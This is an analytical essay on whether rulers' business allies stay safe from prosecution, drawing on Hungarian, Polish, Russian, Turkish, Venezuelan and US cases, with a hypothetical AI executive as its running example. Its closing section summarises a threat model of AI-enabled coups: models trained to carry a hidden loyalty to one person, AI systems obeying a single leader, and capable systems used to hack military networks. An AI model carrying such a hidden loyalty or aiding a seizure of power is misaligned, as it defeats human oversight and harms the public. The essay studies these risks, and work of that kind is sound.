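Most of these victories stopped a government from doing something. Someone harmed by a policy can sue, and a judge can order officials to stop. If the government declines to prosecute an ally, usually nobody else can take the matter to court. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973) the US Supreme Court held that a private citizen has no legally recognized interest in whether the state prosecutes someone else. American judges could therefore rule against Trump often without putting any of his allies at risk of prison.

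Brazil's judges could do more because they ran their own inquiry, which preserved evidence while the chief prosecutor was friendly to Bolsonaro. Even so, prosecutors did not charge him over the coup plot until February 2025, more than two years after he left office. The seven men convicted with him had all been officials or military officers, so the trial is weak evidence about the risk to businesspeople.

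Israel comes closest to an example of a ruler's private ally being tried while the ruler is in office. Prosecutors charged Shaul Elovitch, who controlled the telecommunications company Bezeq, with bribing Netanyahu through favourable coverage on a news site he owned, in return for regulatory decisions that were very lucrative for Bezeq. Elovitch and Netanyahu deny it. The publisher Arnon Mozes is a defendant in another of the cases. An attorney general chosen by Netanyahu brought the charges in 2020, and the trial continued through nearly four years of Netanyahu's latest government. In November 2026 the judges told Baharav-Miara that the chance of conviction was low in two of the three cases, those involving Elovitch and Mozes. If the two businessmen are acquitted, it will be because independent judges found the evidence too weak, and they will have spent more than six years as defendants.

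If the AI executive used an unreleased model to break into opposition lawmakers' email for an American president, the victims could ask a judge to order the company to stop, and the judge could fine the company for every day it continued. But no judge could order prosecutors to charge him for past break-ins. His earlier gift of computing time to the president's campaign was complete before anyone could have asked a court to prevent it.

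## What happened to protected allies when the government fell

An ally who was safe only because prosecutors ignored him has the most to fear from a change of government, since the new government can reopen his case. Hungary is the fullest test of this so far, because Fidesz governed for 16 years and then lost almost all its power at once.

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, and he became prime minister on 9 May. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that Tisza won 54 per cent of the vote, the same share that had given Fidesz about two thirds of the seats in 2022. Fidesz had made many of its appointees removable only by a two-thirds vote, which would have protected them from an ordinary majority. But it had also kept an electoral system that greatly favours the winner, and Tisza won eight seats more than it needed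 for two thirds.

### The 17th amendment

Parliament adopted the 17th amendment to the constitution on 13 July. It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, a Fidesz choice who would otherwise have served until 2029. It also set an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, so four of the 15 had to leave on 1 September (Wahl, 2026, *Hungary*). One of them was the court's president, Péter Polt, who had been chief prosecutor for most of Orbán's time in power.

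Other parts of the amendment made the court stronger. The judges regained the power to review budget and tax laws, which Fidesz had taken away in 2010, and the right to elect their own president. *Magyar's first 100 days in office*, a commentary from the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that parliament also removed several subjects, including tax policy, from the list of those that require a two-thirds vote. Future governments will therefore find it easier to change what Tisza does now.

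The amendment also provided for a National Asset Recovery and Protection Office, which looks for public money that the old government's allies may have taken. Magyar calls it a "superauthority" because it can enlist police, prosecutors and tax officials, as Fortune's *Hungary arrests former central bank chief and longtime Orbán ally* (2026) reports.

The chief prosecutor, Gábor Bálint Nagy, had been Polt's chief of cabinet, and his nine-year term had eight years left. He resigned in July after Magyar repeatedly told him to go. Tisza had enough votes to remove him anyway, so his long term gave him little protection. His successor took over in November, and within weeks the office reopened the investigation of Elios, a street-lamp company that Orbán's son-in-law once partly owned.

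The European Commission confirmed Hungary's entry into the European Public Prosecutor's Office on 10 July, so a future Hungarian government can't protect its friends from every prosecutor just by choosing a loyal one. Magyar also had a financial reason to move quickly, because about €16.4 billion in frozen EU funds depended on reforms of this kind.

### Who was arrested, and for what

On 28 September parliament lifted the immunity of Miklós Seszták, a member of Fidesz's small allied party who was national development minister from 2014 to 2018. Two days later a court ordered him held for 30 days. Prosecutors suspect him of taking more than 12 billion forints (about $37 million) in unlawful payments linked to state contracts, according to Xinhua's *Hungary's corruption probes close in on two former ministers* (2026). Magyar said it was the first time since 1990 that a court had ordered a former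 cabinet minister's arrest.

Seszták offered 300 million forints as bail, but the court refused, according to Magyar in ma.hu's *Háromszázmilliós óvadékért sem szabadulhat Seszták Miklós* (2026). Inkei's *Zárolta a hatóság Seszták Miklós vagyonát* (2026) reports that in November the authorities froze up to 9.09 billion forints' worth of his property, including his house and a car showroom.

Police also took Balázs Hankó, Orbán's last culture minister, into custody on 28 September. Prosecutors allege that he and another suspect misused money from the National Cultural Fund 1,079 times between September 2025 and March 2026, at a cost of 17.3 billion forints. Fidesz calls the detentions political revenge, according to Euronews' *With two Orbán-era ministers detained, Magyar's 'Operation Purge' takes shape* (2026).

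The best-known suspect is György Matolcsy, who was Orbán's economy minister and then governor of the central bank until 2025. In January 2026 nobody had yet questioned him about the money missing from the bank's foundations. Police arrested him on 21 October. Prosecutors say that in February 2025, shortly before he left the bank, one of the foundations signed a sham agreement to lend out its securities. They believe this gave control of the foundation's assets to people he could influence, so that he and his son could invest them for their own benefit. They had not yet calculated the loss, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Prosecutors Seek 3-Month Extension of Former MNB Governor György Matolcsy’s Detention* (2026). Matolcsy has denied wrongdoing.

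Ministers and central bankers are officials, so their arrests are weak evidence of what happens to private allies. One of the investigations into Seszták concerns purchases by the state bus company, Volánbusz. In that case, police had already arrested Dániel Jellinek, who runs the property company Indotek and held no public office (Inkei, 2026, *Közel hárommilliárd forint értékben foglaltak le vagyontárgyakat a Volánbusz-ügy egyik gyanúsítottjánál*). The former head of the state's asset-management company was also arrested. Jellinek's arrest shows that a businessman can be arrested soon after a change of government, but it doesn't show how many others are safe.

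None of these steps is a conviction. A court can detain a suspect to stop him from fleeing or interfering with witnesses, and it can freeze his assets so he can't sell them before a trial. A Budapest court has extended the detention of Seszták and Matolcsy until the end of January 2027, according to Novinky's *V Maďarsku prodloužili vazbu exministrovi i bývalému guvernéru centrální banky* (2026). In late November both were still suspects in open investigations, and they may never stand trial if the evidence turns out to be weak.

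Still, several months in a cell is a kind of punishment, and it came less than five months after the government changed. Even an ally who expects to be acquitted has reason to fear being jailed.

### The richest ally loses a contract

OSW calls the businessman Lőrinc Mészáros the main beneficiary of public contracts under Orbán. In 2022 a consortium he owns with László Szíjj won a 35-year concession to run Hungary's motorways. The payments would have totalled about 23 trillion forints, or roughly $71 billion. In September 2026 the transport minister, Dávid Vitézy, said the company had taken on practically no business risk, and the government declared the contract void. Magyar announced criminal complaints and told Mészáros that repaying the damage might count in his favour, according to Népszava's *A kormány semmisnek tekinti és felmondja a 35 éves autópálya-koncessziót* (2026).

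The government moved to end the concession in November. Magyar says the owners will get no compensation (RTL, *Felbontja Mészárosék 23 ezer milliárdos autópályaszerződését a kormány*, 2026). But he did not explain the legal basis when he announced the decision (Budapest Business Journal, *Hungary to End Motorway Concession Deals, Magyar Says*, 2026), and the companies may challenge it in court.

The government can cancel a contract much more easily than it can convict the contractor, because it is a party to the contract and doesn't have to prove a crime. An ally whose wealth comes from the state can therefore lose a great deal without being charged. But Mészáros can keep what he has already earned from the motorways unless the state recovers it. A new law may help the state do so, since OSW says it covers assets obtained through privileged access based on political connections as well as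 those obtained unlawfully. That test is worryingly broad, because plenty of people with political connections have won contracts without breaking any law, and they could reasonably complain that the state had changed the rules afterwards.

The recovery office also has limited staff. By early October it had taken over four investigations and planned to take on four to six more by the end of the year, according to Népszava's *Négy-hat újabb ügy átvételére készül az NVVH az év végéig* (2026). The office may never pursue many of the smaller beneficiaries of 16 years of Fidesz government.

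### Did Magyar repair the rule of law or abuse it?

Magyar has now removed a president with a constitutional amendment and judges with an age limit, much as Orbán used amendments and a lower retirement age to get rid of judges he didn't want. In August Tisza's deputies elected András Baka as the new president with 140 votes, while Fidesz boycotted the election. Orbán had cut short Baka's term as head of the Supreme Court with the same kind of measure that removed Baka's predecessor as president.

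Sulyok said that the democratic rule of law in Hungary had "come to an end", according to the American think tank CEPA. But he signed the amendment after Magyar threatened to have parliament impeach him if he didn't. McCarthy (2026) at the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank sympathetic to Orbán's policies, argues in *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty* that the threat undermines Magyar's case, because parliament had no need to write an amendment to remove one man if it could have impeached him.

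Impeachment was not an easy alternative. In Hungary the Constitutional Court decides whether to remove an impeached president, and it can do so only if he deliberately broke the law. Fidesz had chosen the judges, and Parliament was accusing Sulyok of having lost the public's confidence, which is not against the law. Magyar preferred the amendment because it spared Tisza a trial it would probably have lost. But that also supports McCarthy's complaint, because a fixed term gives a president little protection if parliament can end it without proving anything.

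McCarthy also proposes that reforms should be general and neutral and should apply only to the future. Ending Sulyok's term was not general. The age limit for judges is general and restores a rule from before 2012, but it removed people already in office. Parliament also limited prime ministers to eight years and members of parliament to twelve, counting years already served. The first limit prevents Orbán from returning as prime minister, and the second will keep many Fidesz politicians out of the next parliament. Both limits apply to Tisza too, but its members have served hardly any of their allowed time. I find these limits the hardest part of the package to defend, because voters had already removed Fidesz from power and could decide for themselves whether to bring it back.

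Much of McCarthy's paper is about whether Hungary can still resist the EU on migration and family policy. A country can have independent courts whether or not it resists the EU on those issues.

Supporters of the amendment reply that Fidesz had left people in place who could have paralysed the new government. OSW's best example is the Budget Council, staffed by Fidesz appointees, whose refusal to approve the budget could have led to the dissolution of parliament. Polt joined the Constitutional Court in 2025 for a 12-year term, so an age limit that applied only to future judges would have let him stay until 2037.

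The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that often criticized Orbán, took a position between these two. It accepted that a government could replace senior office-holders, but only under the conditions set by international and EU law. In June, before parliament voted, it published those conditions and suggested how to apply them to the president, the head of the Supreme Court and the constitutional judges.

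Other critics of Orbán are uneasy too. Jakub Jaraczewski, a rule-of-law researcher, asks in *Magyar’s Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Visegrad Insight, 2026) whether Magyar can repair the rule of law without breaking it. Sadurski says Magyar is fighting fire with fire, and that it is not yet clear whether this is good for Hungarian democracy.

I think the answer depends on what the new office-holders do. The Constitutional Court is now a stronger check on paper, because it can strike down Magyar's budgets, a power it lacked over Orbán's for most of his rule. But Tisza has enough votes to choose the four new judges alone, and we can't yet tell whether they would rule against the party on anything important.

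Prime Minister Magyar's public comments make it harder to believe that prosecutors are deciding for themselves, though the arrests may be fully justified. He announced Matolcsy's arrest on Facebook on a day when prosecutors had not named Matolcsy, and he celebrated the order to detain Seszták.

### Poland: new prosecutors, old courts

Donald Tusk's coalition replaced Law and Justice in Poland in December 2023, but it had neither the presidency nor the three-fifths majority needed to override a veto. President Duda sent the coalition's bills on the Constitutional Tribunal and the judicial council to the Tribunal, which the old government's appointees still controlled. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice had supported, took office in August 2025 and also used his veto. Bogdan Święczkowski, the Tribunal's president since December 2024, was Zbigniew Ziobro's deputy when Ziobro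 was both justice minister and chief prosecutor.

Tusk's government also took the exceptional step of no longer publishing the Tribunal's rulings. Law and Justice had done the same in 2016, but Tusk's government had a better reason, because some of the judges held their seats unlawfully. Wahl reports that the legal scholars John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele think the European Commission released Poland's frozen funds too early. They want Hungary to get its money only once it is applying the new laws.

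Prosecutions were easier to start than court reforms. Law and Justice had put the justice minister in charge of every prosecutor, so Adam Bodnar gained that power the day he became minister. He still legally needed the president's consent to dismiss the top career prosecutor, Dariusz Barski. In January 2024 Bodnar avoided this requirement by declaring that Barski's appointment had never been valid. The Tribunal disagreed, so defendants can now argue that the charges against them are void.

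In March 2024 police arrested Michał Olszewski, a priest whose foundation had received large grants from a fund for crime victims that Ziobro's ministry ran. He spent about seven months in custody and denies wrongdoing. Paweł Szopa, the founder of a patriotic clothing brand, had sold electricity generators to a government agency, allegedly at inflated prices. He went abroad, but the Dominican Republic sent him back in October 2024 to face charges. Neither man held public office. Prosecutors brought cases against both men within a year of the change of government, and did not need a supermajority or a reformed court to do so.

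Ziobro himself has been harder to prosecute. In November 2025 the Sejm lifted his immunity so that prosecutors could accuse him of 26 offences, most of them related to the same fund. He denies them and says the government is persecuting him. By then he was in Hungary, where Orbán's government gave him asylum. He lost that refuge when Orbán was defeated, and went to the United States.

Poland asked the United States to extradite Ziobro in July 2026, but only for 19 of the 26 alleged offences. A country can usually try an extradited suspect only for the offences covered by his extradition, unless the country that sent him agrees to more. Ziobro may therefore avoid trial on the other seven even if the request succeeds in full. Before he can be extradited, an American judge has to approve the evidence, and the secretary of state then makes the final decision.

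The Dominican Republic did not protect Szopa, because it had no political reason to keep him. A friendly foreign leader may value a former minister as a symbol of persecution. A businessman like Szopa, who sold generators, usually doesn't have that value, although one who could bring money or technology might be worth protecting.

### Venezuela: Maduro went, his government stayed

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas and flew them to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. Both pleaded not guilty. But the Venezuelan opposition did not take power. The supreme court told Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over, and her brother Jorge continued to lead the National Assembly.

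Prosecutors in New York had also charged Diosdado Cabello, the interior minister, and Maduro's son, an assembly member, in the same indictment. American forces didn't capture either man, and Cabello remained interior minister after the raid. The indictment had little effect on those who stayed in Venezuela, where their colleagues still controlled the police and courts.

The supreme court that had protected Chávez's government and then Maduro's also survived the raid, and the assembly, which the ruling party controls, will choose its new justices. An ally who feared only Venezuelan prosecutors was probably nearly as safe in February 2026 as he had been in December. But his safety now depended on Rodríguez, who might favor different people.

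### What decides whether protection outlives the protector

What happens to protected allies depends more on whether the ruler's party loses power than on whether the ruler does. The next most important factor is who controls the prosecutors. Tusk gained control of them with an ordinary majority, while Magyar was helped by having enough votes to force out the chief prosecutor, Nagy, who had eight years left in his term. If Magyar's party, Tisza, had won 120 seats instead of 141, it could have formed a government, but Nagy could have stayed and kept the old cases closed. Guatemala's president had that problem for more than two years.

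Allies' safety also depends on the form of their protection. They are safest if it was written into law before the government fell, and most exposed if they relied on prosecutors not pursuing them. Hungary could reopen the Elios investigation because the authorities had merely closed it. If Orbán's parliament had legalized what Elios was accused of, as Italy's did with false accounting, Magyar could not have made those past acts criminal again. An American pardon is just as final for federal crimes.

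Even so, a new government has to find the evidence before the time limit for prosecution expires, and it has to be able to reach the suspect. It will also tend to pursue cases involving famous people or large sums, because it has few investigators and wants to show voters results. Someone who did the old government one small, secret favour may escape because nobody investigates it.

The AI executive who gave computing time to a campaign faced only a 0.36 per cent chance of punishment once the ruler controlled the chief prosecutor. Suppose he has no pardon and thinks the ruler's party has a 50 per cent chance of losing power before the time limit for prosecution expires. Suppose a new government would then have a 60 per cent chance of being able to revive the case, and that he would face the original 28.8 per cent risk if it did. On these invented figures, a possible change of government adds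 a risk of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.288, or about 8.6 per cent, which is 24 times the risk he faces while the ruler is in power. Almost all of his risk comes from the next government, so he has a strong reason to help the ruler stay in office.

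## Business allies whom rulers later turned against

A ruler could still turn on an executive who helped him stay in office. He might want to give the company to a closer friend, or resent something the executive said in an interview. Several businesspeople who helped a ruler have lost their companies to him, and some have gone to prison.

### A promise no court can enforce

A ruler's ally can't enforce the ruler's promises in court, so he lacks a reason for trust that companies have when they sign a contract. An honest court wouldn't enforce a promise to ignore the ally's crimes, and a captured court won't enforce even lawful promises against the ruler. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which the ruler would gain if people believed his promises, but they know he can break them without penalty.

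*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) mathematically models leaders who need supporters to win power and are tempted not to reward them afterwards. In the model, a leader whom nobody else can judge recruits only limited support, because people expect him to cheat them. He does better if he organizes his supporters into a court that could bring him down, more like a gathering of medieval barons than a bench of judges. If he cheats one supporter, the others hear of it and desert him.

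Meng, in *Accessing the State*, similarly argues that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other powerful people access to the state, which makes them possible challengers. The AI executive lacks this protection because he holds no office. He also can't count on the ruler's other supporters to protect him, because they don't know about his secret gift to the ruler and would not notice a broken promise.

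Constitutional governments have a milder form of the problem. *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (Law, 2005) discusses sovereign immunity and the difficulty of enforcing a judgment against a state. But a businessman in a country with independent courts can at least make the government prove its case before taking his company.

Capture removes that safeguard too. A prosecutor who drops cases on the ruler's orders will probably also bring them on the ruler's orders. An ally who broke the law for the ruler is especially exposed, because the ruler doesn't have to invent a charge.

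### Russia: Berezovsky and Khodorkovsky

Boris Berezovsky made his fortune in cars and oil in the 1990s and largely controlled Russia's main television channel, ORT, although the state owned 51 per cent of it. During the parliamentary campaign of late 1999, ORT attacked the rivals of Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, and promoted a new party that supported him. Putin became acting president on 31 December.

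Berezovsky lost his protection less than a year after Putin took power. By May 2000 he was publicly opposing Putin's plan to weaken regional governors, and that August ORT criticized Putin's response to the sinking of the submarine *Kursk*. Prosecutors summoned Berezovsky over money missing from the airline Aeroflot, and in November he announced from abroad that he would not return to Russia.

Britain gave Berezovsky asylum in 2003. He later sued his former associate Roman Abramovich in London for more than $5 billion, claiming that Abramovich had used threats of Kremlin action to make him sell his share of the oil company Sibneft too cheaply. The judge rejected the claim in 2012, finding that Berezovsky was an unreliable witness who had never owned part of Sibneft, and that Abramovich had been paying him for political protection. Berezovsky could no longer provide this protection once he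 had quarrelled with Putin. Abramovich stayed on good terms with the Kremlin and sold Sibneft to a state company for $13 billion in 2005.

Putin tolerated Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos and Russia's richest man, but the two were not allies. Putin was widely understood to have told magnates in 2000 that they could keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. The bargain was unwritten, so Putin could decide what counted as breaking it. Khodorkovsky financed opposition parties, and in February 2003 he complained to Putin in person, on camera, about corruption in a state oil deal.

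Armed agents arrested Khodorkovsky on his plane in Siberia on 25 October 2003. The tax authorities demanded more than $27 billion from Yukos. In December 2004 the government auctioned the company's main oilfields for $9.35 billion to an unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. The tax claims had some basis, since Yukos had sold oil through shell companies in low-tax regions, but other oil companies had used similar schemes and survived. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison before Putin pardoned him. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders $50 billion. Russia lost its last appeal in the Dutch courts in October 2025 and still refuses to pay.

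### Hungary: Simicska

Lajos Simicska had known Orbán since school and managed Fidesz's finances for years. After 2010 his construction company, Közgép, won large public contracts. He also owned the newspaper *Magyar Nemzet* and the news channel Hír TV. The two men fell out after the 2014 election, partly over an advertising tax that hurt Simicska's media companies. On 6 February 2015 several of his senior editors resigned, and he called Orbán an obscene name in several interviews.

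The government punished Simicska mainly by giving its business to others. The procurement authority barred Közgép from public tenders that year for allegedly supplying false information in a bid, and state advertising went to newer pro-government media. He supported the opposition party Jobbik, but Fidesz won again in April 2018. *Magyar Nemzet* closed within days, Simicska sold his businesses that summer, and Hír TV went back to supporting Orbán. By then, Lőrinc Mészáros had replaced him as the most favoured contractor.

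Simicska never stood trial, although the chief prosecutor was loyal to Fidesz. Simicska knew a great deal about how the party had raised its money, which may have made Fidesz reluctant to have him tried. Knowing damaging secrets may therefore help protect an ally from prison, though it did not save Simicska's companies.

### Turkey: Koza İpek

Fethullah Gülen's movement helped Recep Tayyip Erdoğan weaken Turkey's old judicial elite, and Gülen urged Turks to vote for the 2010 court reform. After the two sides fell out in 2013, Erdoğan's government used the courts and regulators against businesses linked to the movement. In February 2015 the banking regulator took control of Bank Asya, which Gülen's followers had founded.

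On 26 October 2015, six days before a parliamentary election, an Ankara judge put trustees in charge of 22 companies in Koza İpek, a group with gold mines, two television channels and several newspapers. Turkish law allows this if there is strong suspicion that someone is using a company to commit certain crimes. The judge acted on suspicion that the companies were financing terrorism, although no court had convicted the owners of anything. Two days later police forced their way into the television stations, and the trustees soon had the newspapers praising the government.

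After the coup attempt of July 2016, which the government blamed on Gülen, an emergency decree moved such companies to the state's deposit insurance fund, which eventually ran about a thousand of them. Some of the owners may have financed the plotters, but the government had taken over Koza İpek almost nine months before the coup attempt. The group's head, Akın İpek, was in London, and a British judge refused to extradite him in 2018. His brother Tekin, who had stayed in Turkey, went to prison.

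### Venezuela: the oil minister, his associate and the middleman

Tareck El Aissami, a former vice-president of Venezuela, resigned as oil minister in March 2023 as police began arresting people around him. Police arrested him in April 2024, along with Samark López, a businessman whom the US Treasury had called El Aissami's front man when it sanctioned both in 2017. Prosecutors allege that officials sold crude oil through the cryptocurrency regulator and shell companies to evade financial controls, and put the loss at about $5.55 billion. An analysis reported in *Caso PDVSA Cripto y Tareck El Assami*, in the newspaper Diario Las Américas, describes the purge as an attempt to "recentralize the loot". That motive might explain why prosecutors moved against the defendants when they did, though it would not make them innocent.

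The trial began in April 2026. *Caso Pdvsa-Cripto* (Fermín, 2026) reports that the case involves 57 defendants, about 2,500 pieces of evidence and 300 witnesses. By mid-November the court had heard three officials and gone through fewer than 30 documents. Some lawyers think a verdict could take at least seven years at this rate, and many of the accused have already waited more than three years. Three of the accused are drivers who, their families say, had only recently started working for others in the case.

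El Aissami once belonged to a government that controlled the courts. In June, according to El Nacional's *Caso Pdvsa-Cripto* (2026), he protested that a prison director was telling the judge how to run a hearing and that the judge was complying.

Alex Saab, a Colombian-born businessman who grew rich on Venezuelan government contracts, lasted longer. He became more valuable to Maduro when US sanctions forced Venezuela to trade outside Western banks. After police in Cape Verde arrested him in 2020 at US request, Delcy Rodríguez, then Maduro's vice-president, helped run an international campaign for his release and called him an innocent diplomat. President Joe Biden pardoned him in 2023 in exchange for American prisoners, and Maduro later made him a minister.

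After replacing Maduro in January 2026, Rodríguez dismissed Saab, and in May she deported him to the United States. *Maduro ally Alex Saab pleads guilty in federal money laundering case* (Goodman, 2026) explains that Biden's pardon was narrowly worded and that American investigators had immediately begun looking for crimes it didn't cover. On 15 September Saab pleaded guilty to money laundering. He agreed to forfeit $195 million and cooperate with prosecutors, who could call him as a witness against Maduro. A judge will sentence him on 20 January 2027, according to La Prensa's *Alex Saab recibirá su condena el 20 de enero tras declararse culpable* (2026).

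Saab had been loyal, as far as anyone knows, and his party was still in government. He lost his protection because Rodríguez became leader and needed good relations with Washington more than she needed him.

### The United States: Trump and Musk

Musk had been Trump's biggest donor, but the two men quarrelled within days of Musk leaving the government at the end of May 2025. Musk called Trump's main tax and spending bill an abomination. On 5 June Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money would be to "terminate Elon's Governmental Subsidies and Contracts". Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that takes American astronauts to the International Space Station, then backed down that evening. Tesla's shares fell 14 per cent in a day, before the government had taken any action against the company.

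Musk said the following week that he regretted some of his posts, but in early July he announced a new political party. Trump suggested that officials should examine the subsidies Musk's companies received and, when a reporter asked about deporting Musk, said he would have to take a look.

Trump carried out very little of this. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that most were essential to the Defense Department and NASA. Musk's AI company, xAI, received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that July. Trump's bill ended a tax credit for buyers of electric cars, which hurt Tesla, but it applied to every carmaker and the plan predated the quarrel. The clearest personal setback came just before the public break, when Trump withdrew the nomination of Musk's friend Jared Isaacman to run NASA.

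Musk and Trump shook hands at a memorial service in September. By November, Musk was dining at the White House and Trump had nominated Isaacman again. Musk's new party never got going, and he went back to funding Republicans.

Musk had advantages that Khodorkovsky lacked. The government had no ready substitute for SpaceX's rockets, and American courts would have heard a lawsuit over cancelled contracts. Musk also made peace with Trump. The quarrel is therefore weak evidence of how Trump would treat a less useful ally who refused to apologize.

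### How many allies lose their protection?

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often rulers turn against business allies, because businessmen who keep their fortunes rarely make the news. The best count comes from Russia, where the state has taken over many private companies since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Burkhardt, Richter and colleagues found in *From original sin to war expropriation* (2026) that 12 per cent of the billionaires on the Forbes Russia lists for 2021 to 2023 had faced a nationalization, an attempted seizure or a forced sale. That was 25 people out of 204, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nationalisation hits 10% of Russian billionaires* (2026).

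The figure may be too high, because the researchers counted every sale of Russian assets after 2022 as involuntary, and some owners probably wanted to leave. But few people who lost a company could get it back. Prosecutors filed about 170 seizure claims in four years, and bne IntelliNews reports that only five defendants successfully challenged one.

Most Russian billionaires have kept their fortunes. Three quarters of those on the 2021 list were still there in 2025, according to Russia.Post's *Study Explores How Russian Billionaires Have Navigated Sanctions* (2026), and some of the others may have lost money for ordinary business reasons. Putin's old associates from St Petersburg did especially well. Russia.Post names Gennady Timchenko, the brothers Arkady and Boris Rotenberg, and the brothers Mikhail and Yuri Kovalchuk among those who became oligarchs in the 2000s. All five were still rich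 in 2025, and Burkhardt and colleagues list Putin's inner circle among the main beneficiaries of the recent seizures.

But we count people as part of the inner circle partly because they never fell out with Putin. A list of his important allies made in January 2000 would have included Berezovsky.

Research on purges mostly covers officials in dictatorships. In *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, Goldring and Matthews (2021) studied 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020. They found that dictators were more likely to purge first-generation elites, who were powerful enough to negotiate their own positions, and tended to imprison them rather than just dismiss them. Baturo and Olar (2026) studied dismissals and reshuffles, and conclude that autocrats rely more on routine ways of managing their elites than accounts focused on conflict suggest. An ally who loses favour may therefore lose only access.

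The Russian figures give a rough estimate of the AI executive's risk of punishment. A 12 per cent loss over four years is a little over 3 per cent a year, or about 15 per cent over the five years in which American prosecutors could charge him. About 60 per cent of the Russian seizures led to no criminal case against the former owners. If the executive faced the same odds, and a ruler who had turned on him could be sure of a conviction, his chance of punishment would be 0.15 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent, which is roughly 17 times the 0.36 per cent he faces while he stays in favour. The Russian rate is probably too high for an American ally, since it comes from a wartime autocracy, but he could ignore the risk only if it were very small.

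### What came before a fall, and what protected the others

In most of these cases, the ally had begun to act independently in politics. Khodorkovsky funded opposition parties, Berezovsky and Simicska opposed the leaders they had helped, and Musk announced a new political party. Oleg Tinkov, the founder of a large Russian bank, did much less. The day after he called the invasion of Ukraine "crazy" on Instagram, the Kremlin told his executives that it would nationalize the bank unless they cut all ties to him, according to a BBC report on MyJoyOnline.

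Berezovsky, Simicska and İpek also controlled television channels. A friendly channel is useful to a ruler before an election, but its owner is also a greater threat than other allies if he changes sides.

An ally can avoid these dangers by keeping quiet, but he can do little if the ruler is replaced, as happened with Saab, or needs money, as in Russia, where the war is expensive. According to The Moscow Times (2026), the billionaire Suleiman Kerimov offered the state 100 billion rubles ($1.38 billion) at a closed meeting with Putin in March 2026, and the budget later received 220 billion rubles in what officials called gratuitous contributions. The state took the gold-mining magnate Konstantin Strukov's company in 2025, even though he lived in Russia, belonged to Putin's party and gave money to the army. Prokopenko (2024), in *What's Driving Russia's Biggest Property Redistribution in Thirty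 Years?*, writes that property in Russia now depends on personal approval instead of law.

Money and a home abroad kept Berezovsky and İpek out of prison but did not protect their companies in Russia and Turkey. Both can also make a ruler doubt an ally's loyalty. Of 20 Russian billionaires who faced confiscation proceedings, 14 lived abroad permanently or had held foreign residency. Saab's foreign connections made him useful to Maduro but also gave the United States a reason to pursue him.

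Being hard to replace seems to have helped Musk most. Trump could not quickly find another company to fly astronauts. Orbán, by contrast, could find another builder, and Putin could give Yukos's oilfields to a state company because the oil would keep flowing under new managers.

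## Whether AI company insiders could count on the same protection

The head of a frontier AI company might be even harder for a president to replace than the owner of a rocket company, and could also offer the president more, because the most capable AI systems might help a leader stay in power indefinitely. But with the same systems, the president might no longer need that person's help.

### How a few people could seize power with AI

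In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They mean AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, able to surpass the best human experts at things like hacking, weapons design and political strategy. They think leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try.

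Anyone who attempts a coup today needs help from soldiers and officials, who may refuse. The authors describe three ways in which AI could make that help unnecessary:

- A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey him alone. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and the designers might never settle what the robots should do if an order is illegal.
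- An insider could hide a loyalty in a model. A chief executive could have his company's AI systems train the next model to serve him secretly, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors until one of them controlled military equipment.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. They could use them to break into military computers, or to plan how to dismantle a country's checks and balances without appearing to.

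The authors say little about punishing the people responsible. They mostly want laws that make companies adopt safeguards, and AI systems that follow the law themselves. They also point out that hiding a loyalty in a model may not be illegal, in which case even an independent prosecutor could not charge anyone for that alone. The prosecutor might still find another offence, such as fraud if an executive sold such a model to the government and lied about how it worked.

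### Company ties to the White House in 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political fund that supports Trump. People have also moved from the industry into government. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, used to work for Scale AI. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. An executive with friends in office has more reason than others to expect a sympathetic hearing, although these donations and appointments are legal and a government needs some officials who understand the technology.

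On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers only vaguely to future laws.

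The companies have since agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company has promised that by 31 December it will form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The pledges set no date for the auditors to finish. They are also voluntary, so an insider could not be prosecuted just for ignoring them.

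The government's side of the arrangement is run entirely by the executive branch. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force that deals with the companies. The president can dismiss both of them. In October the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. If an auditor discovered that a company had made a model loyal to the president, the company's board would presumably hear about it, but any officials who heard about it would work for the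 president.

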